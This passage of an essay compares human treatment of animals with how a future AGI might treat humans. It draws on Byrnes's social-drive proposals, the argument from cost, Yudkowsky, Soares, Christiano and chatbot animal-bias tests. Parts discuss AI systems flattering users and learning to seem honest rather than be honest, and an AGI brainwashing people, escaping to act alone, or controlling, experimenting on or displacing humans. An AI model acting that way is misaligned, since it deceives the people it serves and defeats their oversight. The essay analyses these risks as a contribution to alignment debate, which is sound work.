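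| What the researchers led students to believe | Took Elaine's place when they could leave early | Took her place when they had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine was unlike them | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine was like them | 91% | 82% |

Students who thought Elaine was unlike them mostly left if they could, as Byrnes's account of looking away would predict. Those who thought she was like them mostly helped even when they could have left, so they probably wanted more than relief from an unpleasant sight. Each group had only 11 students, so the percentages are imprecise. But animals are about as unlike us as a victim can be, and it is nearly always easy to stop watching them.

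More recent research suggests that people also avoid empathy because it is tiring. In 2019 Daryl Cameron and his colleagues reported 11 experiments with 1,204 people, who repeatedly chose between two decks of cards. If they chose one deck, they had to feel what a person in a photograph was feeling. If they chose the other, they had to describe the person's appearance. On average, they chose to empathise about 35% of the time. They avoided it even when the person looked happy, which suggests they were not only trying to escape unpleasant feelings.

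An AGI might not find empathy tiring, and if resources were abundant, *c* would be low, so it could help people while giving up little. But if it could edit its own mind, it might also be able to switch off an unpleasant feeling at will, which would make *d* low too. It would have a reason not to do this if it cared about people for their own sake, just as a loving parent would refuse a pill that removed the love. Byrnes expects the motives he proposes to survive self-modification if they work at all, though he says he has not thought about this carefully.

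### Minds that people prefer not to see

People cause some of the failures on Byrnes's list in themselves. *Inhuman animals* (Gradidge, Alcañiz-Colomer and Loughnan, 2023) reviews research on people who say they care about animals and also eat them. In one study, people who rated 32 kinds of animal tended to credit the edible ones with less of a mind. In another, participants learned about an unfamiliar animal, Bennett's tree kangaroo. Those who read that people hunt it for meat credited it with less of a mind, although they had never eaten one.

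In 2010, Steve Loughnan and his colleagues published an experiment that is closer to everyday life. They gave 108 people either dried beef or nuts to eat, supposedly for another purpose, and then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten the beef felt obliged to care about fewer kinds of animal than those who had eaten the nuts, and thought a cow deserved less moral concern.

Convenience therefore seems to influence what people believe about animals' minds, but correcting the belief doesn't necessarily restore sympathy. Gradidge and colleagues describe studies in which people accepted evidence that pigs are intelligent and sociable, yet showed no more moral concern for them. Pig farmers who thought pigs had a greater capacity for hunger were no more concerned about them than other pig farmers were. People also avoided information that might make them think better of farm animals' minds.

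Most of this research is about meat, and the review calls for more on laboratories, bullfights and zoos. Gradidge and colleagues note that people see threatening animals as more competent and can feel awe towards them. Trophy hunters may therefore not think lions are stupid, and a hunter may want to kill a lion partly because he admires it.

In 2019 Lucius Caviola and his colleagues published a questionnaire to measure speciesism, which means giving a being less moral weight because of its species. It includes statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans". People's scores were stable over four weeks. Those who scored high were less inclined to give money or time to help animals, and tended to score higher on racism and sexism.

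In ten further studies with 4,662 participants, published in 2021, Caviola's group asked when it is acceptable to harm a few individuals to save more. People accepted this more readily when both the victims and the beneficiaries were animals than when both were humans, partly because they thought animals suffer less. But the difference remained when the researchers described the animals as more capable of thought and suffering than some humans. People objected most to sacrificing humans, followed by dogs, chimpanzees and pigs.

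So understanding a victim's mind accurately may not be enough to prevent harm. A person can believe that a pig suffers as much as a human and still follow a strict rule against harming the human while weighing harm to the pig against the benefits. An AGI that learned its morality from people might learn to treat species differently in this way, and the strict rule would not necessarily protect humans.

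Children seem to favour humans over animals less strongly than adults do. In two studies reported in 2021, Matti Wilks, Caviola and two colleagues gave dilemmas to 622 people, some of them adults and the rest children aged five to nine. Most of the children would save ten pigs rather than one human, while most adults would save one human rather than a hundred pigs. Some of the difference may arise because children don't fully understand what is at stake. But the difference also suggests that people learn part of their speciesism, so an AGI's upbringing could matter as well as its drives.

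### Caring for laboratory animals

Laboratory staff can't avoid the animals for long, since they feed them, clean their cages and often kill them. In the early 1990s Mary Phillips studied how scientists in American laboratories thought about pain. The scientists readily agreed that animals feel it. They usually gave an anaesthetic during surgery, but seldom gave painkillers afterwards, and most had never considered doing so. Their attention was on the experiment, and they rarely thought about what the animal was experiencing.

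Technicians often find this harder. The sociologist Arnold Arluke, who spent years observing laboratories, found that staff treated most animals as research material but made pets of a few, giving them names and treats. Some also had rituals for killing, or euphemisms for it such as "sacrifice". A technician who has a favourite rabbit can still feel sympathy, but has found a way to limit it to what the job allows.

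Caring about laboratory animals can wear down the people who work with them. In a study published in 2020, Megan LaFollette and her colleagues surveyed 801 people who worked with laboratory animals in the United States and Canada. Staff who reported more stress and pain in their animals, or less support from other people, tended to report more compassion fatigue, a kind of exhaustion that comes from caring for those who suffer. Many of the staff wanted to give the animals more toys, nesting material or company. The survey can't show what caused the exhaustion, and it misses anyone who had already quit.

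Sympathy has probably improved the treatment of laboratory animals, through better cages and more pain relief, but it has rarely led the people who feel it to stop the experiments. An AGI that felt sorry for its human subjects might likewise keep them comfortable while continuing the research.

### How approval becomes pride

Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want others to like them. He writes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) that the circuit fires most strongly when you and Zoe are paying attention to each other, such as when she looks you in the eye. If she feels good at that moment, she is probably feeling good about you, so you learn to want her to be pleased with you in particular. Byrnes calls this Approval Reward.

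A wish for approval could produce several familiar motives. A student whose friends admire vegetarians might stop ordering meat in front of them, which is following a norm. She might also hope to become known as the best vegetarian cook in the group, which is seeking status. If she then travels alone to a country where nobody knows her, she might still refuse meat because she likes being the kind of person her friends would admire. This is pride, and it needs only an imagined audience. Byrnes suggests that people may imagine how they look to others 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, and each time feel a weak form of the pleasure that real approval gives.

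A commenter questioned whether a wish for approval could explain why people punish those who break norms, since nobody would expect praise for punishing until it was already common. Byrnes replied that such punishment could begin with ordinary quarrels. People get angry when someone obstructs what they want, so everyone learns that anger shows what a person values, and can then show their own values by getting angry at the right people.

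Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argue in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) that a hidden desire for prestige drives much of human behaviour. Byrnes treats prestige as only one result of Approval Reward, along with norm-following and pride. He admits that the two views make similar predictions about everyday human behaviour. The difference could be large for an AGI. An AGI that followed norms only to gain prestige would drop them once nobody could find out, but one that took pride in following them might not.

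Whether a wish for approval restrains someone depends on whose approval they want. A lion hunter may feel ashamed in front of strangers but proud in front of his hunting club. Other doctors accepted the Tuskegee study for decades, so the researchers' wish for approval probably helped to continue it. If those doctors had been disgusted, the same wish might have stopped the study within a year.

### Whose approval would an AGI want?

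According to Byrnes, people most want approval from those with whom they have a lot at stake. He says his nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him. A young AGI might similarly want the approval of its developers, who can change it or shut it down. If it later became so powerful that humans could no longer affect it, their approval might come to matter less to it, as the four-year-old's did to the boy.

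Programmers might prevent this by specifying whose approval counts, but that would not determine how the AGI gets it. Suppose the AGI wants to please a man called Hugh. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes points out that Hugh's approval shows that the AGI seemed good to him, but it may not have been good. He expects an AGI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest.

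Current chatbots have a similar problem. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five leading AI assistants often told users what they wanted to hear, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. Although these systems do not have brain-like drives, developers trained them partly on people's approval, which flattery can win.

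Byrnes warns that a superintelligence that wanted human admiration could brainwash people into becoming its fans, then alter their brains so that they could feel far more adulation than anyone can now. The wish for admiration restrains human celebrities partly because they can't change their audience's minds at will and have to please people more or less as they are.

An AGI might also seek approval from other AGIs rather than from humans. Human opinion could then matter as little to them as a lion's opinion of the hunter matters to a hunting club.

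### What would still impress anyone?

A costly signal has to be hard to afford, so owning a palace will prove very little when robots can make one for almost nothing. But some things will stay scarce however rich everyone becomes. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch described "positional goods", whose value depends on other people not having them. For example, only one agent can be the first to prove a theorem or own the original of a painting.

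Many status goods are harmless, and AGIs that competed for status by making discoveries might be very useful to us. But people born before AGI would be limited in number and irreplaceable, and an AGI could show its status by controlling some of them, much as Henry III showed his with a white bear in the Thames. An AGI could also show its status through restraint, for example by leaving a valuable planet alone. Which display it chose would depend on what the other AGIs admired.

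This is guesswork, since nobody has observed a society of AGIs. They may also need costly signals less than humans do. Such signals are useful when an audience can't check a quality directly, and AGIs might be able to inspect one another's code and resources. But a drive can persist after it stops being useful. If engineers copied the human desire for status into an AGI, it might enjoy an impressive display even if its rivals would learn nothing new from it.

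### When nobody can punish it

Byrnes was long undecided about whether kindness and honesty depend on a rough balance of power. His 2026 post presents the question as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist.

When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. The pessimist argues that he imagines this because it could happen, however unlikely it is. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would ever detect, so it might have no such thought to restrain it. The wish for approval would then lead people of similar power to cooperate, but it would not lead an AGI to cooperate with humans. The pessimist adds that people tend to start behaving in strange or harmful ways when they have no social contact, or unchecked power over others.

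The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to someone who can't punish them. They may try to live up to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and a cartoon character can't be brainwashed into liking them. Byrnes's honesty also doesn't depend much on the risk of disapproval. He worries about lying to people who wouldn't mind, but is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident that he is right. He seems to be protecting his self-image as an honest person.

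The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who ran Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. This is a weak example because Lee's government detained opponents without trial, and he still had voters, courts and foreign governments to consider.

Economists have tested a mild version of this question with the "dictator game", in which one person receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger who has no say. In 2011, Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments and found that people gave away 28% of the money on average, and that 36% of them gave nothing. In a 1994 version by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what, and about two-thirds of people gave nothing.

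Some generosity remains when nobody can find out, but much of it disappears. The stakes in these games are small, and participants still live in a society that has taught them to share. In a more extreme case, John Cutler ran secret experiments in Guatemala, and his wish for approval affected whom he told about them but didn't stop him from running them.

Animals can't shame the people who harm them, and where a norm protects animals, other humans usually enforce it. In this respect, the treatment of animals fits the pessimist's view. If an AGI were more powerful than all humans combined, there might be no one to enforce norms that protect us, unless other AGIs cared about us. Byrnes concludes that some of the motives the optimist relies on can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AGI's designers set them up in the right way.

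### What Byrnes would build

Byrnes would leave bloodlust, status seeking and teenage angst out of an AGI. The simplest way to remove spite would be to fix *f* so that it was always positive and the AGI never saw anyone as an enemy. The AGI could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims.

An AGI that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others, because the proposed circuit uses one's own feelings to detect other people's. Byrnes therefore thinks designers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training. A commenter on the post raised another difficulty, suspecting that whatever process produces allies also tends to produce adversaries, and that a more capable system would increasingly resist attempts to separate the two.

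Status seeking is harder to remove than spite because, according to Byrnes, it comes from Approval Reward, which he wants to keep as a check on sympathy. An AGI that cared only about making people feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or replace humanity with something that felt more pleasure. Approval Reward could give it other concerns, such as respecting what people want and keeping its promises.

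Byrnes hopes to get the pride without much of the status seeking by choosing where the pride comes from. A man might become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine and comes to admire others who love it too. Byrnes calls these paths "person-first" and "desire-first". He thinks the person-first path would probably produce an AGI that lies and cheats for approval. On the desire-first path, designers would make the AGI dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things. It might then come to admire honest, clear thinkers and take pride in being one.

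The result would be what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It could read every book and website but not act on the world directly. It would study the dangers of more powerful AI and tell people their options, even if they didn't like the answer. Unlike Elon Musk's idea for a curious AI, this one doesn't rely on curiosity alone to protect people. The AGI would also need humanlike sympathy and a wish to share what it had learned.

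Byrnes calls this his favourite plan but says he hates it and expects it to fail. People might ignore the AGI's advice, or it might persuade them of something false. If it cared too little about the future, its advice would be poor, and if it cared too much, it might escape and act on its own. Byrnes hopes for a level of concern between the two, since some humans seem to have found one.

Two commenters doubted that the motive Byrnes wants to copy is what it seems. One suggested that people unconsciously calculate status when choosing which truths to pursue. The other thought that confidence in being right includes some expectation that one's peers will eventually agree. Byrnes replied to the first that status is too abstract for genes to specify as a goal, and that people sometimes stand up for principles even when they expect everyone to scorn them. His reply is plausible, but it relies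 on the theory of social drives that is in doubt. If the commenters are right, a truth-seeking AGI could still want an audience and might manipulate that audience.

Others question whether an AGI needs human motives. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motivations only need to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it meets. *Endogenous alignment* is more sympathetic to Byrnes. It compares the problem to raising children, and argues that parents can teach a child not to hit because the child already has instincts that make such teaching work. Both could be right, since humanlike instincts might be one way, but not the only way, to make an AGI teachable.

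### Concern for people, and for whom else?

Designers would also have to decide whom the AGI should sympathise with. Human sympathy seems to respond to faces and voices, and extends to charming animals and sometimes to teddy bears. Byrnes is inclined to tune an AGI to care specifically about people. The welfare of animals would then depend on how much people wanted them to do well, and he thinks people mostly do want this when they don't have to give anything up for it.

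The aim is understandable, since an AGI that cared equally about all animals might decide that eight billion humans mattered less than trillions of fish. But many people who harm animals would have to give something up to spare them, even when resources are abundant. A trophy hunter would lose the hunt, and a zoo visitor would lose the sight of a living polar bear. An AGI that valued animals only because people wanted it to would have to weigh those losses against the wishes of people who object, and it would not count the animal's own suffering separately.

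Even an AGI built to care about people might not care about all of them equally. A commenter imagined a national security AGI that cared less about people the further they were from it, geographically or ideologically. Someone ten times as far away would count for a hundredth as much if concern fell with the square of the distance, and a ten-thousandth as much if it fell with the fourth power.

Byrnes is also unsure whether to fix an AGI's values in advance. Locking in a judgement such as "torture is bad" leaves less room for moral progress, and the judgement may fit badly with a world that neither the designers nor the AGI yet understands. But if no values are fixed, designers can't predict what the AGI will eventually want. He leans towards leaving values open to change, as human societies do, and trusting the AGI to use foresight to protect the ones it considers important. Leaving values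 open has had mixed results for animals in human societies, which have abolished bear-baiting but also introduced factory farming.

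## How far can human conduct towards animals predict an AGI's conduct?

People mistreat most animals because doing so is useful to them. An AI that had no use for humans would lack this reason. This is the basis of the argument from cost, which holds that a powerful AI would have little reason to mistreat humans because it would gain nothing by exploiting them and lose little by sparing them.

The argument often comes up on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning. An essay posted there, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, gives a full version of it:

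1. Animals on factory farms suffer as a side effect of getting something valuable out of them.
2. A technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so they would not suffer as a side effect of its using them.
3. Once it was much stronger than humans, it could keep them alive and comfortable with a tiny fraction of its resources.
4. If it cared about them even slightly, it would therefore do so.

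The essay predicts that humanity will be comfortable but powerless. About four billion galaxies are within reach, and humanity would get only a small share of them, because a larger share would use up matter that the AI wanted for itself. People would be comfortable within that share because treating them badly would not save the AI any resources.

The fourth step depends on the AI caring about people at least a little. The essay suggests that the AI might learn to care from training on human writing, and compares that care to what people would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us wouldn't want the octopuses to die out if we could save them safely while giving up very little.

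Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI would not have a reason to spare Earth merely because it would lose little by doing so. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar panels, leaving a gap so that sunlight could reach Earth would mean giving up about one part in two billion of its energy. The same fraction of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he won't send you $77 just because you ask. However, he couldn't send $77 to all eight billion people if they asked, because that would cost more than $600 billion. An AI would have only one humanity to save, so it could give up the energy if it were inclined to be generous.

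Readers of the LessWrong essay raised the more practical problem that sparing humans might take few resources eventually but many at first, if the AI was in a hurry to turn the Earth's surface into computers. The author agreed that an AI willing to spare few enough resources could let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

### The hunter who pays

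Trophy hunting is a counterexample to the second step. Clients pay to shoot lions even though they would be materially better off not hunting.

The argument from cost overlooks wants that can only be satisfied by an act that harms someone. An AI would spare people if

*v* > *c* + *u* + *t*

where *v* is how much it values their welfare, *c* is the cost of sparing them, *u* is what it would gain by using them for some further end, and *t* is how much it wants the harmful act, or the experience the act provides, for its own sake. Abundance brings *c* and *u* close to zero. If *t* is also zero, a very small *v* is enough, as the argument claims. But suppose *v* is 2 and *t* is 3. The AI would then harm people however rich it became.

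This weakens the claim that people would live well more than the claim that they would survive. Hunters, zoos and laboratories all need a supply of living animals, so an AI with similar wants would have a reason to keep some humans alive. It might even breed them, but it would have no reason to leave them alone.

The counterexample also covers only a small part of what people do to animals. Nautilus' *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (2025) reports that people raise and kill more than 200 billion vertebrates each year, nearly all for food. Trophy hunters kill a tiny number by comparison. The argument from cost correctly explains most of the harm. Recreational fishing is the large exception, since anglers release most of the fish they catch.

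An AI with some narrow, inhuman goal probably wouldn't want to hunt people. But the argument that an AGI would spare us because doing so would take few of its resources assumes it has absorbed a little human concern for weaker creatures. An AI that learned this concern from people could also have learned their curiosity, their attraction to rare things and their taste for spectacle. If people discovered a civilisation of octopuses, many would want to protect it, but some would want to put its members on display.

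### Horses and kindness

People also spend money to keep animals that bring them no material benefit. Cars and tractors made most working horses unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. A few of the remaining horses were still useful, and people kept others because they loved them.

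Later events are more encouraging. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 25 million in 1920 to about three million in 1960, but the number of horses then more than doubled as families with money to spare took up riding. Abundance helped in this case because people who were fond of horses could afford to keep them.

Yudkowsky and Soares are not reassured by the example of horses. They think that if the human population fell by the same proportion as the horse population did, it would be the worst thing that had ever happened to us. They also think horses would have done worse if people could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride. Although a good substitute can spare a laboratory mouse from an experiment, it would make riding horses unnecessary. An AI that kept humans for their company might likewise replace them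 with something that suited its tastes better.

Affection has preserved horses, but the surviving animals have little control over their lives. People decide which ones breed, castrate most of the males and sell those they no longer want.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more general argument from human kindness in a 2023 exchange with Soares. He thought people collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting what weaker creatures want. He argued that an AI might need only a trillionth of its resources to leave humanity in reasonable comfort, so it could be a million times less kind than people are and still spare us.

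Christiano's figure for humans seems plausible. The world economy produces over $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of it is a little over $100 million. Zoos and aquariums alone spend about three times that on conservation in the wild. But foreign hunters in South Africa also spend more than a millionth of world output. If a tiny share of human kindness is enough for an AI to save us, a similarly small desire for trophies might lead it to harm some of us. Christiano was answering the fear that an AI would be indifferent to people, and he explicitly set aside the case of an AI with spite or other strong wants incompatible with human survival.

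Soares replied that most of the many ways to care about what a weaker creature wants might turn out badly for it. For example, an AI could grant people's every wish, and they might ruin themselves by wishing unwisely. He guessed that if humans met a young alien species, they would teach it the value of friendship instead of just satisfying its desires. Christiano answered that most people who were trying to help would ask the aliens first, and would try something else if the aliens hated the idea. Decent people usually treat each other this way. Animals can't answer that question, so our treatment of them gives little evidence about whether a powerful helper would listen.

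### An AI with other wants

Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection is that an AI would probably not want humanlike things. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, they predict that its desires will be strange and complicated. If they are right, people's treatment of animals is poor evidence about AI, since the AI would resemble neither a conservationist nor a trophy hunter. It could still kill everyone by using the Earth for something else, but it would do so out of indifference, like a builder who destroys an ants' nest.

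They also doubt that a humanlike wish to preserve nature would save us. People's other tastes influence which parts of nature they protect. Many people admire pandas, but hardly anyone campaigned for the giant earwig or the gastric-brooding frog, and many people would be glad if the mosquitoes that spread malaria went extinct.

People might also want to alter the animals they preserved. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their way through the flesh. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that with good enough technology, we might make the larvae numb their victims, or alter such insects to lay their eggs in plants. An AI might find some human states of mind just as unpleasant, and breed people who had no music or never felt lonely. It could regard this as an improvement, much as we would regard the changes to the fly.

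This danger differs from the hunter's because the AI in this example is trying to look after something it values. The people it produced might even be happy, but neither they nor most people alive today would have chosen the change.

### How humans differ from animals

Even an AGI with humanlike motives would not stand to humans exactly as humans stand to animals.

| Difference | How it could protect humans | How it could endanger them |
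|---|---|---|
| Humans can speak and bargain | They can explain what hurts them and offer something in return | They can also organise resistance, which gives an AGI a reason to control them |
| Designers choose an AGI's drives | They can leave out spite and the desire for status | They may also leave out sympathy |
| An AGI may have no human law or peers | It has no rivals to impress with a trophy | Nobody can punish or shame it |
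| Humans made the AGI | They can shape and test it before it becomes powerful | They could build a rival, so it may see them as a threat |

Communication can improve how people treat animals. In parts of Mozambique, a wild bird called the greater honeyguide leads people to bees' nests, where they take the honey and leave wax for the bird. Claire Spottiswoode and her colleagues reported in 2016 that honey hunters' traditional call raised the chance that a honeyguide would lead them from about 33% to 66%. People have no need to capture these birds, because cooperation works so well.

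But the honeyguide has something to offer people. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. This helps the weaker party only if it can keep its property and live on what it earns. A horse in 1930 could still pull a cart, but its work might no longer pay for its hay. Humans could face the same problem if an AGI's machines did all human work better and the AGI wanted people's land for something else.

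People can deceive themselves about what a fish feels, but a human can describe pain in detail, which might be more useful as evidence of suffering. An AGI might still not believe the description, just as most people don't take a chatbot's statement that it is suffering as proof that it is. Yudkowsky doubts that most animals feel anything. According to a comment on *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?*, he thinks that experience requires a self, and that a self requires a mind able to represent itself. He admits this is speculative. An AGI could arrive at a similar theory that excluded humans, and then experiment on them without seeing anything wrong with it.

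Designers' control over an AGI's drives is probably the difference that favours humans most. Evolution gave people drives that helped their ancestors reproduce, but designers don't have to give an AGI a love of hunting. Byrnes would use this control to leave out spite, but he expects developers to leave out the social instincts too. The result might be an AGI that is curious about people but feels nothing for them, more like a careless scientist than a hunter.

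How a lack of peers would affect an AGI's treatment of humans depends on its motive. An AGI that wanted admiration would have less reason to harm humans if there were no other AGIs to admire it. If it wanted knowledge instead, it wouldn't need an audience, and it wouldn't face the police, journalists and angry neighbours who do much to restrain human scientists.

Being made by humans would not guarantee that an AGI treated them well. It would learn much of what it knew from human records, so it could understand what people value far better than people understand cows. But it would feel grateful to its makers only if its drives or upbringing produced gratitude. People who had built one AGI could also build another with different goals, so the first would have a practical reason to restrain them while it was still weak enough to lose to a rival. The argument from cost deals with this only by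 assuming that the AI is already overwhelmingly strong.

### When only a few want to do harm

Most people don't want to shoot a lion. Nearly all of South Africa's foreign hunting clients live in North America and Europe, but fewer than one in 100,000 people there went to South Africa to hunt in 2024. Trophy hunting continues because a few people want it and can pay for it, and most others don't stop them. An unusual AGI could therefore do harm even if the average one were harmless.

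As an invented example, suppose there are 100 AGIs, each with a 1% chance of wanting to harm people without any material need. If their motives are independent, the chance that at least one has this wish is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the AGIs are copies with identical motives, the chance that any of them has the wish is only 1%, but if one has it, all 100 do. The expected number of dangerous AGIs is one in both cases.

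| 100 AGIs | Chance that at least one wants the harm | Chance that most of them do |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 63% | Almost zero |
| Ten unrelated groups of ten copies | 10% | Almost zero |
| All identical | 1% | 1% |

Whether independent AGIs are safer than identical copies depends on whether one AGI can act alone. If a single AGI could secretly kidnap and experiment on people, a 63% chance that at least one would do so would be alarming. If the harm required the cooperation or consent of the majority, independent AGIs would be very unlikely to allow it. The other 99 might also police the harmful one, if they cared enough about people. With identical copies, the risk is smaller, but if one were willing to harm people, the rest would be too, so none would object.

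Copies are also easier to test. Suppose a test detects the wish nine times out of ten, and developers discard any AGI that fails. If they test one design and then copy it, the remaining risk is about 0.1%. If they test 100 independent AGIs, the chance that at least one dangerous AGI passes is nearly 10%.

Real AGIs would probably fall between these cases. Developers can easily copy software, so many AGIs might start out the same. But a brain-like AGI would go on learning, and copies with different experiences could develop different desires, as identical twins do. The 1% is arbitrary, and the example doesn't account for others changing an AGI's mind, although people often take up hunting because their friends do.

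### A debate about animals after AGI

In March 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, held a week-long debate on the claim that AGI will go well for animals if it goes well for humans. The debate is relevant to the argument from cost because it concerns how people themselves would treat weaker creatures if AGI made them rich.

Opinion was divided. In the discussion thread, *AGI & Animals* (2026), Steven Rouk saw a slight majority on the side of disagreement, with one cluster of voters who mostly disagreed and another who slightly agreed. Tremlett (2026), in *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)*, posted a summary written by Anthropic's Claude that gives some participants' estimates:

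| Participant | Chance of a good outcome for animals if AGI goes well for humans |
|---|---|
| Simon Eckerström Liedholm, of the charity Wild Animal Initiative | About 30% |
| Michael Dickens | Roughly 50%, with current methods of aligning AI |
| Aidan Kankyoku | About 70% |

Jim Buhler and a few others voted 0% because they thought there were too many possible futures for anyone to answer the question, not because they were pessimistic. Peter Wildeford distinguished two readings of the claim. He was pessimistic about whether the methods that make AGI good for humans would also make it good for animals. He was somewhat more hopeful that a world in which AGI had gone well for humans would be good for animals too, whatever the reason.

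Optimists mostly based their case on cheap substitutes for animal products. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* argues that an animal's brain uses energy and does nothing for the taste of the meat, so it would be surprising if the best way to make meat still involved a creature that could suffer. *The future will be weirder than that* goes further and claims that factory farming could not continue once truly transformative AI arrives.

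Hannah McKay, who researches animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, was more doubtful. New kinds of meat have to overcome technical problems and be accepted by regulators, politicians and shoppers. If each group had an independent 70% chance of accepting the product, for example, the chance that all three would accept it would be about 34%. She also noted that wealthy societies had industrialised animal farming while their stated concern for animals was rising.

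The participants split differently over wild animals. Alistair Stewart, of the Center for Reducing Suffering, pointed out that most people feel at least a little sad when hyenas eat a baby gazelle alive. He thought people might simply order an AGI to stop such things without spoiling nature. Jo, another participant, doubted that many people would ask for this. Jo also worried that humans might settle other planets and take wildlife with them. If most wild animals have bad lives, as Jo assumed, a future that people found beautiful could contain far more suffering than today. Jo held this view tentatively and did not think it was a reason to oppose AI safety work.

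The estimates are informed guesses by people who already cared a good deal about animals, and they range from 30% to 70%, which shows how little anyone knows. The arguments for optimism apply much better to farming than to harm without need. Cultured meat would satisfy someone who wants a cheap burger but not someone who enjoys bullfighting, and AGI would give more people the money to travel to bullfights.

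*Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* includes a guess that a future full of flourishing humans, with almost no present-day animals and no animal suffering, would be at least 90% as good as one in which those animals flourished too. One reader imagined a superintelligent mind making the same calculation about humans. It might decide that a universe of flourishing superintelligences would be 90% as good without any people in it, and would carry less risk of disaster. It might also doubt whether humans were conscious. The reader expected the future to contain both humans and other animals or neither, because a human has more in common with a cat than with such a mind.

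### How chatbots answer questions about animals

Today's language models are the only AIs whose attitudes to animals anyone can measure, and the results are mixed. The Nautilus article, which argues that AI developers should take animals into account, reports its own informal test from October 2023. Chatbots analysed the ethics of a sentence in which a farmer poisons his neighbour's farm, and the kind of animal on the farm varied. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually mentioned cruelty only if the animals were dogs or cats. If they were chickens, pigs or fish, the models wrote about the harm to the neighbour. Anthropic's Claude 2 did only slightly better.

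When the writers repeated the question about fish in November 2025, ChatGPT listed the suffering and death of the fish among the ethical issues. They also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for the world's ten most pressing ethical issues. Six of its ten answers included animal welfare, but none ranked it in the top three. With so few answers, the true rate of inclusion could be from about 30% to 80%. The models would still give recipes for any animal except cats and dogs.

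Researchers ran larger tests in 2025. Arturs Kanepajs and his colleagues released AnimalHarmBench, which scores models' answers to more than 4,000 questions by whether they are likely to increase or reduce harm to animals. Scores differed clearly between models and between kinds of animal. Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and two colleagues asked models 1,003 questions about statements that favour one species over another. The models usually recognised the bias but seldom condemned it. On questionnaires designed for people, they expressed slightly less speciesism than humans do, but when they had to choose, they were more likely than people to save one human instead of several animals. The preference for the human disappeared when the researchers described the human and the animal as having equal mental abilities.

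That last result could be bad for humans, because a model that ranks beings by mental ability rather than species would favour a human over a pig but might favour a superintelligence over a human.

Training can also change these attitudes, perhaps with side effects. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* warns that customers who dislike lectures about meat might push companies to train models to be indifferent to animals, and that the indifference could spread. It cites an experiment in which a model began to act like Hitler after researchers trained it on 90 statements that fitted his biography, such as having moved to Munich at 24 and owning a German Shepherd. Indifference to animals may not spread so easily, because human writing is full of people who eat meat without thinking about it and are kind to their neighbours, and a model could learn to be like them.

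Chatbot tests are not strong evidence about how a brain-like AGI would treat animals, including whether it would enjoy a hunt or how far it would go to satisfy its curiosity. A language model first learns to predict text that people have written, and developers then adjust it to give answers they approve of. Its answer to a question about fish therefore depends on what people have written about fish and which answers the developers rewarded. A brain-like AGI would develop its wants from its own drives and experience, and it might read everything people have written about cruelty without caring about any of it.

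The tests also measure what an AI says more than what it does. Most people would say on a questionnaire that animal suffering matters, including many who buy products every week whose production causes it. A better test would give an AI agent a goal it could reach faster by hurting animals, without mentioning their welfare, and record what it did.

Language models are more relevant to the argument from cost, at least to the version in which AIs pick up a slight concern for humanity from human writing. If developers build AGI out of language models, a chatbot that now objects to poisoning fish, though it will explain how to fillet them, is a small piece of evidence that concern for weaker creatures can survive training.
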